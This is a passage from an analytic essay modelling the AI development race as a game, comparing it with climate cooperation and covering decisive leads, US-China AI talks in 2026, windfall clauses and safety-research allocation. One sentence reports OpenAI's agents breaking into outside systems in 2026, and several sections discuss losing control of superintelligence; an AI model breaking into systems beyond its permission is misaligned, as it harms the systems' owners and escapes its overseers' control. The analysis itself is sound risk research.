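Suppose that the follower gets nothing, the cost is 10, the risk is 20% and the catastrophe costs each player 90. Going first beats going second once the prize V exceeds 12.5, but it is profitable only above 35. At V = 20, the first player can expect −12 and the second −18, so each tries to be first. If the catastrophe costs 180, these payoffs fall to −30 and −36. The gap is still 6, so the players don't change their behavior. The suicide region, where they race despite an expected loss, now extends up to V = 57.5.

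Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. If both sides can retaliate, a country that does not launch first can expect to survive, so the destruction a nuclear war would cause is only a reason not to launch. More destructive weapons make that reason stronger. A developer that waits has no such protection from someone else's misaligned AI.

The algebra is correct, but it covers only half of the two-developer table. Tan's players choose between deploying first and letting the rival deploy first, as in the columns where the rival builds. Doom drops out there too, but not when the rival holds back, and p* comes from that second comparison. In the example with V = 20, both players would get 0 if neither deployed, which beats both −12 and −18, but Tan's players cannot choose that outcome. Tan acknowledges this when he distinguishes his model from RAND's (discussed below), saying that he studies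 a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration "is the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

The cancellation also assumes that the catastrophe is equally likely whoever deploys. If each player believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, the loss affects the comparison again, but as a reason to go first. A further assumption is that waiting does not reduce the risk. In Tan's model, safety research reduces the risk over time, but he compares both payoffs at the same moment. If one player's waiting led the other to deploy later too, and that cut the risk from 20% to 15%, waiting would be worth 4.5 to a player with 90 at stake and 9 to one with 180, so the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

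Tan derives two remedies from the same algebra. The first is for a regulator to require whoever deploys first to post collateral, and to keep it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Only the first player would face this penalty, so it would not cancel out. The collateral has to be 2|D| to make the players wait until deployment benefits the two of them together. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post twice the loss from global ruin, and expects the measure to work best against smaller disasters. The second remedy is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower a share of about 39% would have the same effect as the full collateral, and an equal split would remove the reason to go first.

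He also predicts that a limited disaster, a "warning shot", will not slow the race, because the prize will still be there afterwards. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026, which followed incidents with its own agents, are weak evidence against this, because they were temporary and the models involved were not the kind whose first owner takes everything.

### Would a lead be decisive?

W and V stand for a prize that nobody has ever won, and people seriously dispute whether anyone could. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that countries with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly every cognitive task, would "wield complete dominance over those who don't" have it. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote him alongside an essay in which Amodei urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *Please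 don't win the AI race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that opposes this aim, quotes President Trump's promise that America will win. Amodei has since called for developers to slow down. His two positions are compatible, because someone can think both that the prize is enormous and that the risk is above p*.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject racing but first lay out the reasoning behind it. AGI could automate most labor, and many AGI systems working together could greatly speed up economic growth and research. Economic and technological superiority would then lead to military superiority, and eventually to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the whole world. If AI systems also speed up AI research, a small lead can grow. Suppose a developer is three months ahead when its systems make research ten times faster. By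 the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made thirty months of progress at the old pace.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead of this kind would last. People who argue for racing assume that at some level of capability, a developer can dominate rivals one level behind. But it may take a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15, and large gaps are hard to keep. Pushing the frontier forward may take more effort than catching up, and a follower can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model. It can also steal the model. On a five-level security scale, where the top level can keep out the most capable states, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A state that is falling behind could sabotage the leader's data centers or even bomb them. Military strength also still depends on large numbers of weapons, and progress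 in robotics has been slow.

They also concede that better algorithms might let a leader pull away faster than others can follow, and they consider the question open. Even Anthropic, a frontier company, has been cautious about how fast a lead would translate into power. Conitzer cites an essay it published in 2026, according to which AI capable of improving itself would not immediately change how industry or markets work, because people would still face the same bottlenecks. If that is right, rivals would have time to respond.

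The two sides therefore disagree about how large a lead has to be before it is decisive, which affects what type of game the race is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the case for racing as a table in which a developer gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Their argument about the risks of a race lowers the 2 to 1, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because a developer still gets more from racing alone than from mutual restraint. The game changes only if the 4 falls below 3, which would require winning to be worth less or to carry more risk.

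Katzke and Futerman instead accept that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing self-defeating. If superintelligence could neutralize nuclear weapons, rivals would see a project to build it as a threat to their existence and might attack before it was finished. The case for racing already assumes that rivals understand the stakes, and a project of that scale would be hard to hide from them. Rivals might hold off if they expected to win themselves, but then the state could not count on winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues more specifically that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

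Katzke and Futerman see two dangers besides war. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when losing control of the system is most likely in theory. And if the state kept control, whoever ran the system would have so much power at home that the democracy the system was meant to protect might not survive. If a state had an 80% chance of avoiding each of these three dangers, it would have about a 51% chance of avoiding them all.

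Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their term for a stag hunt. Unlike Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they do not dispute the power of the technology, but they question whether the winner would survive to enjoy it. Their argument's weakness is that a more powerful technology raises W, the value of winning, as well as the danger. If winning were as good as doom is bad, the risk would have to exceed a p* of 50% before restraint could hold. Katzke and Futerman give a reason to expect a higher p but no estimate of it, because they take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

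The prize may also affect the game without being real. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, points out that developers and governments only have to believe in it. The post also contrasts AI with overfishing, where the gains from cheating shrink as the fish run out, while a lead in AI may grow over time. It concludes that AGI is a permanent prisoner's dilemma, while climate change turns into a stag hunt as the damage builds up. The climate claim is doubtful because the stag hunt fitted emissions from 1850 to 2022 poorly. The AI claim depends on developers continuing to think that they can race and stay in control, and the post acknowledges that the game would change if they came to expect to lose control by racing.

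### What happens if you hold back alone

RAND, an American research organization, has published a model that also treats the choice between the two games as a matter of size. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, and a country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

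(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt when c is larger. Say that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and x is 20%. Accelerating alone then raises a country's expected payoff by 24 before the cost of the danger. If that cost is 10, both countries accelerate, and if it is 40, both can hold to the baseline.

Restraint also gets harder as AGI becomes more likely to arrive soon. In a version of the game with many rounds, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn ordinary profits from AI in the meantime. Suppose the danger lowers the payoff by 10, so that accelerating alone is worth a net 14 if AGI arrives. For both countries to stick to the baseline, it has to earn about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone if the chance of arrival is 10% per round, and 14 more if the chance is 50%.

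Tan agrees with Abraham and colleagues that you should race if your rival is racing, because the danger is then there whatever you do. They disagree about whether the rival's choice is still open. For Abraham and colleagues, both countries are still deciding, so an agreement to stay at the baseline can hold if each trusts the other. Tan assumes that the time for that decision has passed. The pauses developers made in 2026 suggest that it had not, at least for companies, though they are weaker evidence about states.

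*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives a state a reason to pause even when its rival races. Only a state that races risks catastrophe, with a probability of 15%. If there is no catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, so a W of 1 means that the winner takes everything. When the two states are level and the size of a lead matters a great deal, a state that pauses while its rival races still has about an 18% chance of finishing first, in which case the rival's unsafe system causes no catastrophe. Pausing unilaterally therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%.

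By the paper's formulas, both states pausing is an equilibrium once the catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, each state does better to pause whatever the other does. If W falls to 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefits, these thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. The paper and Tan differ on whether a player that waits can still win, since Tan's follower has already lost and its caution protects nobody.

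The figure of 1.6 looks low next to the two-developer game above, where a 15% risk would require a catastrophe about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The figures differ because holding back in that game means that nobody wins anything, while in the paper on a moratorium, two states that pause are still competing, and each has an even chance of winning later and safely. The RAND model makes a similar assumption, since one of the countries will build AGI whatever they choose. This assumption makes cooperation look easier than it would be under a permanent ban, and it may suit a temporary pause better.

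### When the loser's system is dangerous too

The moratorium paper's argument for pausing unilaterally works only if the race ends with the first superintelligence. The paper lists this assumption among its limitations, because a state that lost might go on to build its own system. Tan makes the same assumption, while Abraham and colleagues do not quite make it. In their model, a country that accelerates endangers both countries even if it comes second, but two accelerating countries cause no more danger than one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the danger does not end with the first system, because a later, more capable one could be misaligned.

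The two-developer game changes if every system a developer builds carries its own 20% risk, including the one that finishes second, while W = 10, L = −10 and D = −90 stay the same. If both build, the chance of a catastrophe rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Building against a rival that also builds is now worth −32.4, while holding back is still worth −26. Each developer does better to hold back whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust the other. With these payoffs, that is true for any risk above about 11%. Below 10% the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, so it is a stag hunt only between 10% and about 11%.

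Whether the loser's system matters depends largely on whether the winner's lead is decisive. A winner that dominates everyone could stop its rivals from finishing their systems. If the lead is not decisive, a developer deciding whether to race has two reasons for restraint: winning is worth less than advocates of racing promise, and adding a second system is more dangerous, even to the winner.

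## Why it matters who develops the technology first

A country in the climate game has no reason to care which other country cuts its emissions. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, so a tonne warms the planet by the same amount whether it comes from Ohio or Guangdong. Emissions cuts are therefore fungible, meaning that a tonne cut in one place can stand in for a tonne cut in another. The chips in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment were also fungible, because any 150 of them were enough to meet the target.

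Cooperation on climate is cheaper because emissions cuts are fungible, meaning that a tonne cut in any country has the same effect on warming. Suppose cutting a tonne costs €20 in one country and €80 in another. The second country can pay the first €50 to make the cut, which leaves each €30 better off than if the second had made it. Emissions trading and carbon offsets depend on this fungibility, as does adding up national pledges to compare the total with a target.

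Restraint by AI developers doesn't add up the way contributions do in the climate game, because some developers are more careful than others. Suppose two developers are level in the race, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the careful one finishes first and 30% if the careless one does. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 20%. If the careless developer pauses long enough for the other to win, the risk falls to 10%, but if the careful one does, it rises to 30%. The total months of restraint are the same in both cases. The careless developer therefore can't make up for its speed by paying the careful one to stop.

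Who develops frontier AI first matters even if nothing goes wrong. The winner may decide a good deal about how its rivals live, whereas a country does not gain power over others by burning the most coal.

### Blame and borders

Climate policy takes account of who emits carbon dioxide, even though the warming is the same whoever emits it. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", and rich countries agreed to take the lead. The United States has emitted more carbon dioxide since 1850 than any other country, while China emits the most today, and negotiators have argued for three decades about whether past or current emissions should count for more. The European Union's charge on imported steel also depends on where the steel comes from, since an importer pays less if the factory already paid a carbon price in its own country.

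These disputes can make an agreement fail, so the contrast with AI is smaller than the physics suggests. But they are about who should pay, and the same total emissions produce the same warming whoever wins. With AI, who develops the technology affects both the probability of a catastrophe and what the others get if there isn't one.

### How sure you need to be of your rival

In the two-developer game, the fear of losing doesn't change the break-even risk p*, but it means each developer must trust the other more before holding back. The required trust can be calculated from the payoffs for winning (W), losing (L) and doom (D). The figures below come from that calculation and are not a published result.

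Suppose your payoff is W = 1 if you develop the technology first and doom is avoided, and D = −9 if doom occurs, which has probability p = 20%. If your rival pauses, building is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 to you and pausing is worth 0, so you do better by pausing. If your rival builds, joining in gains you (1 − p)(W − L)/2 = 0.4(1 − L), where L is your payoff if your rival develops the technology first and doom is avoided.

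Call your confidence that the rival will pause q. Pausing is the better choice when

q × 1 ≥ (1 − q) × 0.4(1 − L),

which rearranges to

q ≥ 0.4(1 − L) / [1 + 0.4(1 − L)].

| What losing is worth (L) | What you gain by building if your rival builds | How sure you must be that it will pause | Break-even risk p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 17% | 10% |
| −1 | 0.8 | 44% | 10% |
| −5 | 2.4 | 71% | 10% |

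In the top row, losing is half as good as winning, perhaps because the winner sells its medicines and software to everyone. In the bottom row, losing is more than half as bad as doom. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium in all three rows, but a player in the bottom row will hold back only if it is fairly sure the other side will too.

Rival American companies are probably nearer the top of the table than rival states are, because a company that loses to another American company still operates under the same laws, and its staff can find other jobs.

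The table assumes that both players agree on the risk. Suppose instead that each thinks its own system carries a 15% risk and its rival's 25%, with L at −1. Building alone now lowers a player's payoff by only 0.5, because its own system seems safer. If the rival builds too, joining in raises the player's payoff by 1.25, partly because it gives the player a chance to keep the more dangerous system from finishing first. The required confidence rises from 44% to 71%, about the same as if losing were worth −5. This happens even if neither player hates or fears the other, as long as each thinks it is the more careful one.

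That belief has already added a frontier developer to the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic. Their departure may also have made the field as a whole more careful.

### What they say about who should be first

People who argue for winning the race usually describe losing it as close to the worst outcome. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. He considers the race itself dangerous, asking whether the free world will avoid destroying itself along the way, but he thinks losing would be intolerable.

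Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's January essay, in which he calls China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and writes that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." He also names AI companies, his own industry, as the next tier of risk. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying the technology, and that they now have a substantial lead in computing power.

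According to The Decoder, Amodei advocates using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", though he wants democracies to avoid methods that would make them resemble their opponents. This gives American readers a reason to want America to win, but Chinese officials can read it too, and for them it describes what losing would involve. That pushes China's L toward −5 and makes it harder for Beijing to act on Amodei's later call for a slower pace.

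The belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance had shaped policy before either essay was published. Transformer attributes the Biden administration's limits on chip sales to China partly to this belief.

The Trump administration says much the same about leadership and worries less about the risk. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the November 2026 summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States was proud to lead the world in superintelligence and opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. He called the technology "almost completely good", though he said some bad elements need watching. If that reflects his estimate of p, the estimate may well be below the break-even point, in which case building is the better choice whatever China does.

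Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing Chinese state media, reports that Xi Jinping called on China and the United States to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. He did not claim first place for China. This is weak evidence of China's aims, since a country that is behind has strong reason to talk about coordination, and China's 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

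In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubted that there would be any discussions if China were leading. He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and "then roll those out to the world".

In the two-developer game, the leader needs more assurance than the country behind before it pauses. Suppose L is still −1, p is still 20%, and the leader finishes first four times out of five when both countries build. The leader then gains 1.28 by joining a race and must be 56% sure that its rival will pause before pausing itself. The country behind gains only 0.32 and must be 24% sure. A lead may make a government more relaxed about holding talks, but it also means the government gives up more by pausing if its rival builds.

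### The dialogue agreed in September

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington that month, both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, both printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

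A channel of this kind could help the US and China avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking if AI agents accidentally got into the other's infrastructure. This is a practical question because OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in 2026. The article also quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who is at each end of the channel.

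On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times.

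The next day, Bessent announced the most specific result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that this had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

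The military understanding would make losing the race a little less frightening if both sides believed it, and the incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. But neither gives Washington or Beijing reason to expect the other to develop AI more slowly, and the table measures confidence that the other side will slow down.

### If nobody can control the winner

The arguments above assume that the winner stays in control of what it builds. In an essay that VOA quotes, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". If he is right, it makes no difference which country builds it first.

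In the game, W and L only matter if no catastrophe happens, so the higher the risk, the less it matters who wins. With L at −1 and a 20% risk, you need to be 44% sure that your rival will hold back before you do the same. That falls to 11% at a 50% risk and about 1% at a 90% risk. Someone who accepts Wang's view of superintelligence should be willing to hold back on very little trust, even against a rival they despise. At a 20% risk, though, the winner keeps control four times out of five, so people who say it doesn't matter who wins are assuming a much higher risk.

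In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) asks who would control the people who control the AI. He explores an extreme scenario, not a forecast, in which a few companies merge into the security state and elites stop depending on other people's work, so they lose their reason to support democratic institutions or a basic income. He suggests that tyranny by an AI elite might not be much better than catastrophe, even if humans kept control of AI.

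For most citizens of the winning country, W would then be far below what its leaders expect. If W fell from 1 to 0.1, p* would fall from 10% to about 1%. But the people who decide whether to build are the ones who would hold power, not these citizens.

### Sharing the prize

Tan proposes sharing the prize to remove the reason to go first, but sharing also lowers the trust that restraint requires. If the winner must give the loser enough to move both payoffs halfway to zero, W falls from 1 to 0.5 and L rises from −1 to −0.5. The required confidence then drops from 44% to 22%. The break-even risk also drops, from 10% to about 5%, because winning alone is less tempting. Raising the loser's payoff without lowering the winner's would reduce only the required confidence.

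The best-known proposal of this kind is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020. AI companies would promise now to donate much of any extremely large profits they later make. The original aim was fairness. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether the clause would also make the race safer.

In a race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, taking safety precautions slows a team down. How cautious the leader is depends on the size of its lead and on enmity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad a team considers a rival's win compared with a disaster. The leader's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 100%. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, that chance is 20%.

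Now let every firm pledge a share τ of the prize to good causes, and let d be how bad the firms think it is, again compared with a disaster, for the money to go there. Enmity shrinks to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If d is 0.2 and the firms pledge five-sixths of the prize, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the lead of 0.1 is now enough for complete safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.83, and the follower's from 0.1 to 0.75. The leader gains even though it gives most of the prize away, because without the pledge it had only a 20% chance of surviving to enjoy the prize.

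Firms that sign before they know who is ahead also tend to gain. In Bova and colleagues' intermediate case with two firms, signatories gain from pledging the entire prize as long as d is no higher than about 0.4. This limit rises with the number of firms and the enmity between them, so the clause is most attractive where the race is most dangerous. They suggest that the clause should take effect only once all competitors have signed, so that no firm has to fear signing alone. They also find that firms rarely want to leave once they learn their positions, although a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without the clause would only lose money by staying.

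The main weakness is that a winner that promised to share its gains might not pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with that much money might have the power to obstruct the courts. Bova and colleagues answer that firms have a strong incentive to find a credible way to commit. They do, but that doesn't mean they will find one. Bova and colleagues also assume that the prize is divisible and fungible. This is reasonable for profits but much less so for military superiority, because a donation to malaria research would not reassure a government that fears China's or America's army.

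A joint project leaves no loser among its members. Writers on AI governance have proposed a "CERN for AI", modeled on the European physics laboratory that many countries own together. If a shared success is worth 0.5 to each of two states, then at a 20% risk the joint project is worth −1.4 to each. That is better than the −1.8 they get from racing each other but worse than the 0 they get if both wait. The project beats waiting only when the risk is below about 5%, but the partners can wait until then, provided that neither leaves with what it has learned. A joint project between the United States and China is a distant prospect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in the Straits Times preview of the Shenzhen talks, that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

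In its 2018 charter, OpenAI unilaterally pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. A leader that believes the pledge can slow down for safety without fear of being overtaken by OpenAI, and OpenAI may gain more by helping than by losing the race. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, so the pledge covers the rivals whose victory it would mind least. It leaves out any that OpenAI considers reckless or hostile, and the pressure to race is strongest against those rivals.

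## Safety research can move the danger point

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, a spinning wheel picked the threshold, and the students couldn't change the numbers on it. They decided only how many chips to buy. An AI developer decides both how fast to advance and how much to spend on safety work, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment) and to keep them under control if they don't. If this work succeeds, it moves the danger point outward, and a level of capability that would have been too dangerous a year ago may be tolerable now.

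Developers can therefore reach the same capability later and more safely instead of giving it up, an option the climate players lacked. But someone has to pay for safety findings that everyone can use, and developers may use the added safety to go faster.

### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

The takeoff model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts both decisions into one set of equations. It describes a developer during the period when AI takes over AI research.

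In the baseline, the developer uses 50% of its computing power, or compute, for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does.

Capability, F, runs from 0, where AI systems automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where they surpass human scientists in every field. F grows at a rate equal to the current model's research productivity times the square root of the compute used for capability research. Halving that research's share of compute therefore slows growth to about 71% of its previous rate. Productivity rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1, because better models do better research. At the baseline shares, F takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and 18 months to reach 1.

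Safety knowledge, S, grows by 0.086 a month with the baseline 5% of compute devoted to safety. Half of that growth needs no dedicated compute. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share, so quadrupling the share to 20% makes knowledge grow 1.5 times as fast.

The hazard depends on all of these:

hazard = (danger of the current level + danger of the pace) × e^(−S).

Safety knowledge scales down both the danger of the current capability level and the danger of the pace. The first builds up every month that a model of that capability is in use. The second comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It builds up with each gain in capability, so spreading the same gain over more months does not by itself reduce the total.

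A year of safety research at the 5% share adds 12 × 0.086, or about 1.03, to S. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, every later hazard falls to about 36% of what it would have been. A later level that would have had a hazard of 10% a month has 3.6% after one year of research and about 1.3% after two.

The formula has no sharp danger point, but you can set one by deciding how much risk to accept. Suppose a developer will stay at a capability level only if the hazard there is below 1% a month. With no safety knowledge, it has to stop at about 0.11 on the capability index. With one year's knowledge it can go to about 0.22, and with two years' to about 0.36. The paper doesn't report these figures, but they follow from its formulas and parameters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the safety level rises on a schedule that neither firm can change.

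### When waiting helps and when it only prolongs the danger

A developer that pauses capability research but continues safety research gains knowledge that lowers the hazard from then on. It also spends more time with a model that is already dangerous. Whether the pause helps depends on which effect is larger.

Let h be the monthly hazard of the level at which the developer pauses, and R the total hazard still to come if it doesn't pause. With knowledge growing at 0.086 a month, a pause of L months adds

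(h/0.086) × (1 − e^(−0.086L))

while the developer waits, and removes

R × (1 − e^(−0.086L))

from what lies ahead. The last factor is the same in both, so the pause lowers the risk if R is larger than h/0.086, however long it lasts. In words, the danger ahead has to exceed about twelve months' worth of the danger at the current level.

Here is what a one-month pause does at three moments of the 18-month takeoff, calculated from the model's baseline, in which the probability of catastrophe without a pause is 75%:

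| When the pause comes | Hazard added by waiting | Hazard removed from what lies ahead | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.002 | 0.114 | 72% |
| After 15 months, halfway up the index | 0.051 | 0.086 | 74% |
| After 17 months | 0.175 | 0.055 | 78% |

At the start, the model in use is fairly harmless and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so waiting adds almost no hazard. By month 17, the model in use is so dangerous that a month of waiting adds three times as much hazard as it removes. The break-even point, where waiting adds as much hazard as it removes, comes at around month 16. These figures assume that the developer resumes with the compute it had when it stopped. If its compute kept growing, it would pass through the remaining levels faster, and the break-even point would come slightly later.

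Slowing down throughout the takeoff has a similar effect. At the baseline, one extra month of slower progress removes about 0.108 of hazard through added knowledge and adds about 0.026 through longer exposure. If the full-speed takeoff lasted only nine months, the extra month would remove about as much (0.110) but add 0.064, because a shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months.

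So stopping to wait for safety to catch up is good advice at first but becomes bad advice later, at least if the dangerous model stays in use. A developer can also take the model out of use. OpenAI said its September pause covered some uses of its most capable models as well as training, which would reduce the danger from the current level of capability as well as from the pace of development.

The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. In the model, AI systems can speed up capability research tenfold, but the productivity of safety research stays constant. If AI systems also speed up safety research, late pauses look better. A pause at month 17 would start to reduce the risk once safety research ran a little over three times as fast as at baseline. The model also assumes that what a developer learns about safety protects every later AI system equally well, which makes early pauses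 look good. If a technique that works on today's systems fails on much smarter ones, a year of early research might barely reduce the later hazard. Nobody can check this yet because the smarter systems don't exist.

### Who pays for safety

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the same takeoff model to compare taking the extra chips for safety research from customers with taking them from capability research. If the chips come from customers, every capability still arrives when it would have, but people get less use out of the models in the meantime. If they come from capability research, safety knowledge has longer to build up before each capability level, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research frees when it finishes.

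The answer depends on whether those freed chips can serve customers at once. If they can, finishing late is expensive, so taking chips from customers costs less. If they can't, delay costs little, and capability research should give up chips too. One developer's 2026 accounts attribute at least 73% of its compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan calculates that with so many chips already in research, taking some from capability research would cost less than taking them from customers, even if customers could use every chip the research later freed.

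A developer can still reduce the risk substantially by taking chips for safety research only from those serving customers. If customers give up about two months' worth of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and the developer does more of the extra safety research early, when there is the most danger left for new knowledge to reduce, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Starting from 25%, it falls to 14%. The developer loses some sales, but it reaches every level of capability on the same day as before, so its rivals don't gain on it.

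However, this model has a single developer under a regulator and represents rivals only as a deadline. With several developers, each has to decide how much of the safety research to pay for, as each player in the climate game decides how much to put into the shared fund.

### Safety knowledge as a public good

A published safety technique is a public good, meaning that everyone can use it, whoever paid for it, and that one developer's use leaves no less for the others. It is the closest thing in AI to the chips in the climate experiments. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, has a formula in which the risk of extinction falls with the total that everyone spends:

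risk = (1 − φ)·δ + φ·δ·e^(−α·N·x).

Here δ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, α is how effective spending is, and N people each spend x. If the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and a life is valued at about $10 million, as American policymakers do, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk. In most of the scenarios Jones tries, the best choice is at least 1% of GDP, even if future generations are given no weight. He concludes that we are very likely underinvesting.

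His model has one decision-maker choosing for everyone, so nobody in it can free-ride. To add free-riding, suppose n developers fund published safety research, a unit of safety knowledge costs c, and each developer would lose X in a catastrophe. When the remaining hazard H is small, one more unit of knowledge is worth about H·X to the developer that funds it and n·H·X to all of them together. A self-interested developer therefore stops funding research when H falls to c/X, while the group would do best to continue until H falls to c/(n·X).

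So three self-interested developers leave three times as much hazard as they would choose together, and ten leave ten times as much. In the takeoff model's units of knowledge, three developers fall short of the joint choice by about 1.1, or about 13 months of safety research at the baseline share. Adding developers doesn't increase total research, because each newcomer's spending replaces somebody else's.

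This fund is harder to fill than one with a known target, where one player's contribution can decide whether the group succeeds. Each unit of knowledge removes the same fraction of the remaining hazard, so no total makes the group safe and no single contribution is decisive. The developers are therefore in much the same position as the students who faced a wide range.

Developers may do more safety research than this calculation implies, partly because some of it makes their products better. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) points out that few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but wasn't safe. Developers also sometimes commit to safety research in advance. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Compute grows quickly, so this was a much smaller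 share of what the company would have by the end of the period.

### Keeping a safety technique or publishing it

Some safety work makes only its owner's model safer. For example, a company might build monitoring software around its own internal systems, or use data it can't release to train a model to refuse certain requests. This still protects other developers, because a catastrophe that starts at one company hits all of them. But it moves the danger point only for the company that did the work, so two developers at the same level of capability may pose quite different risks.

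Publishing safety research can lower the probability of catastrophe much more than keeping it private. In an example with three developers, each contributes a third of the baseline hazard, and one starts with an extra year's worth of safety knowledge. If that developer keeps the knowledge to itself, only its own hazard falls, to 36% of its baseline value, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 66%. If it publishes and the others use the technique, all three hazards fall by the same proportion, and the probability falls to about 39%.

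So a developer has a selfish reason to publish its safety research, because its rivals' systems can destroy it too. But competition might hold it back. Genuine safety research can also advance capability, and outsiders can't easily tell safety research from capability research, so publishing a technique may give away part of a lead. The calculation above also assumes that nobody changes speed, but rivals that no longer need to do the safety research themselves could use the chips to go faster.

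### Spending the added safety on speed

A developer in a race speeds up until the added risk to itself outweighs the benefit of arriving earlier. Safety knowledge makes each advance less risky, so the developer advances further, which cancels some or all of the safety gain. This is the offset argument.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a rule that makes each of three developers devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%. The developers respond by raising capability research from 50% of their compute to 75%, which is all they have left, so the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%. By the model's formulas, it would fall to about 46% if they kept their old speed. Adding a common rule on speed to the 25% safety share lowers the probability to 4.1%.

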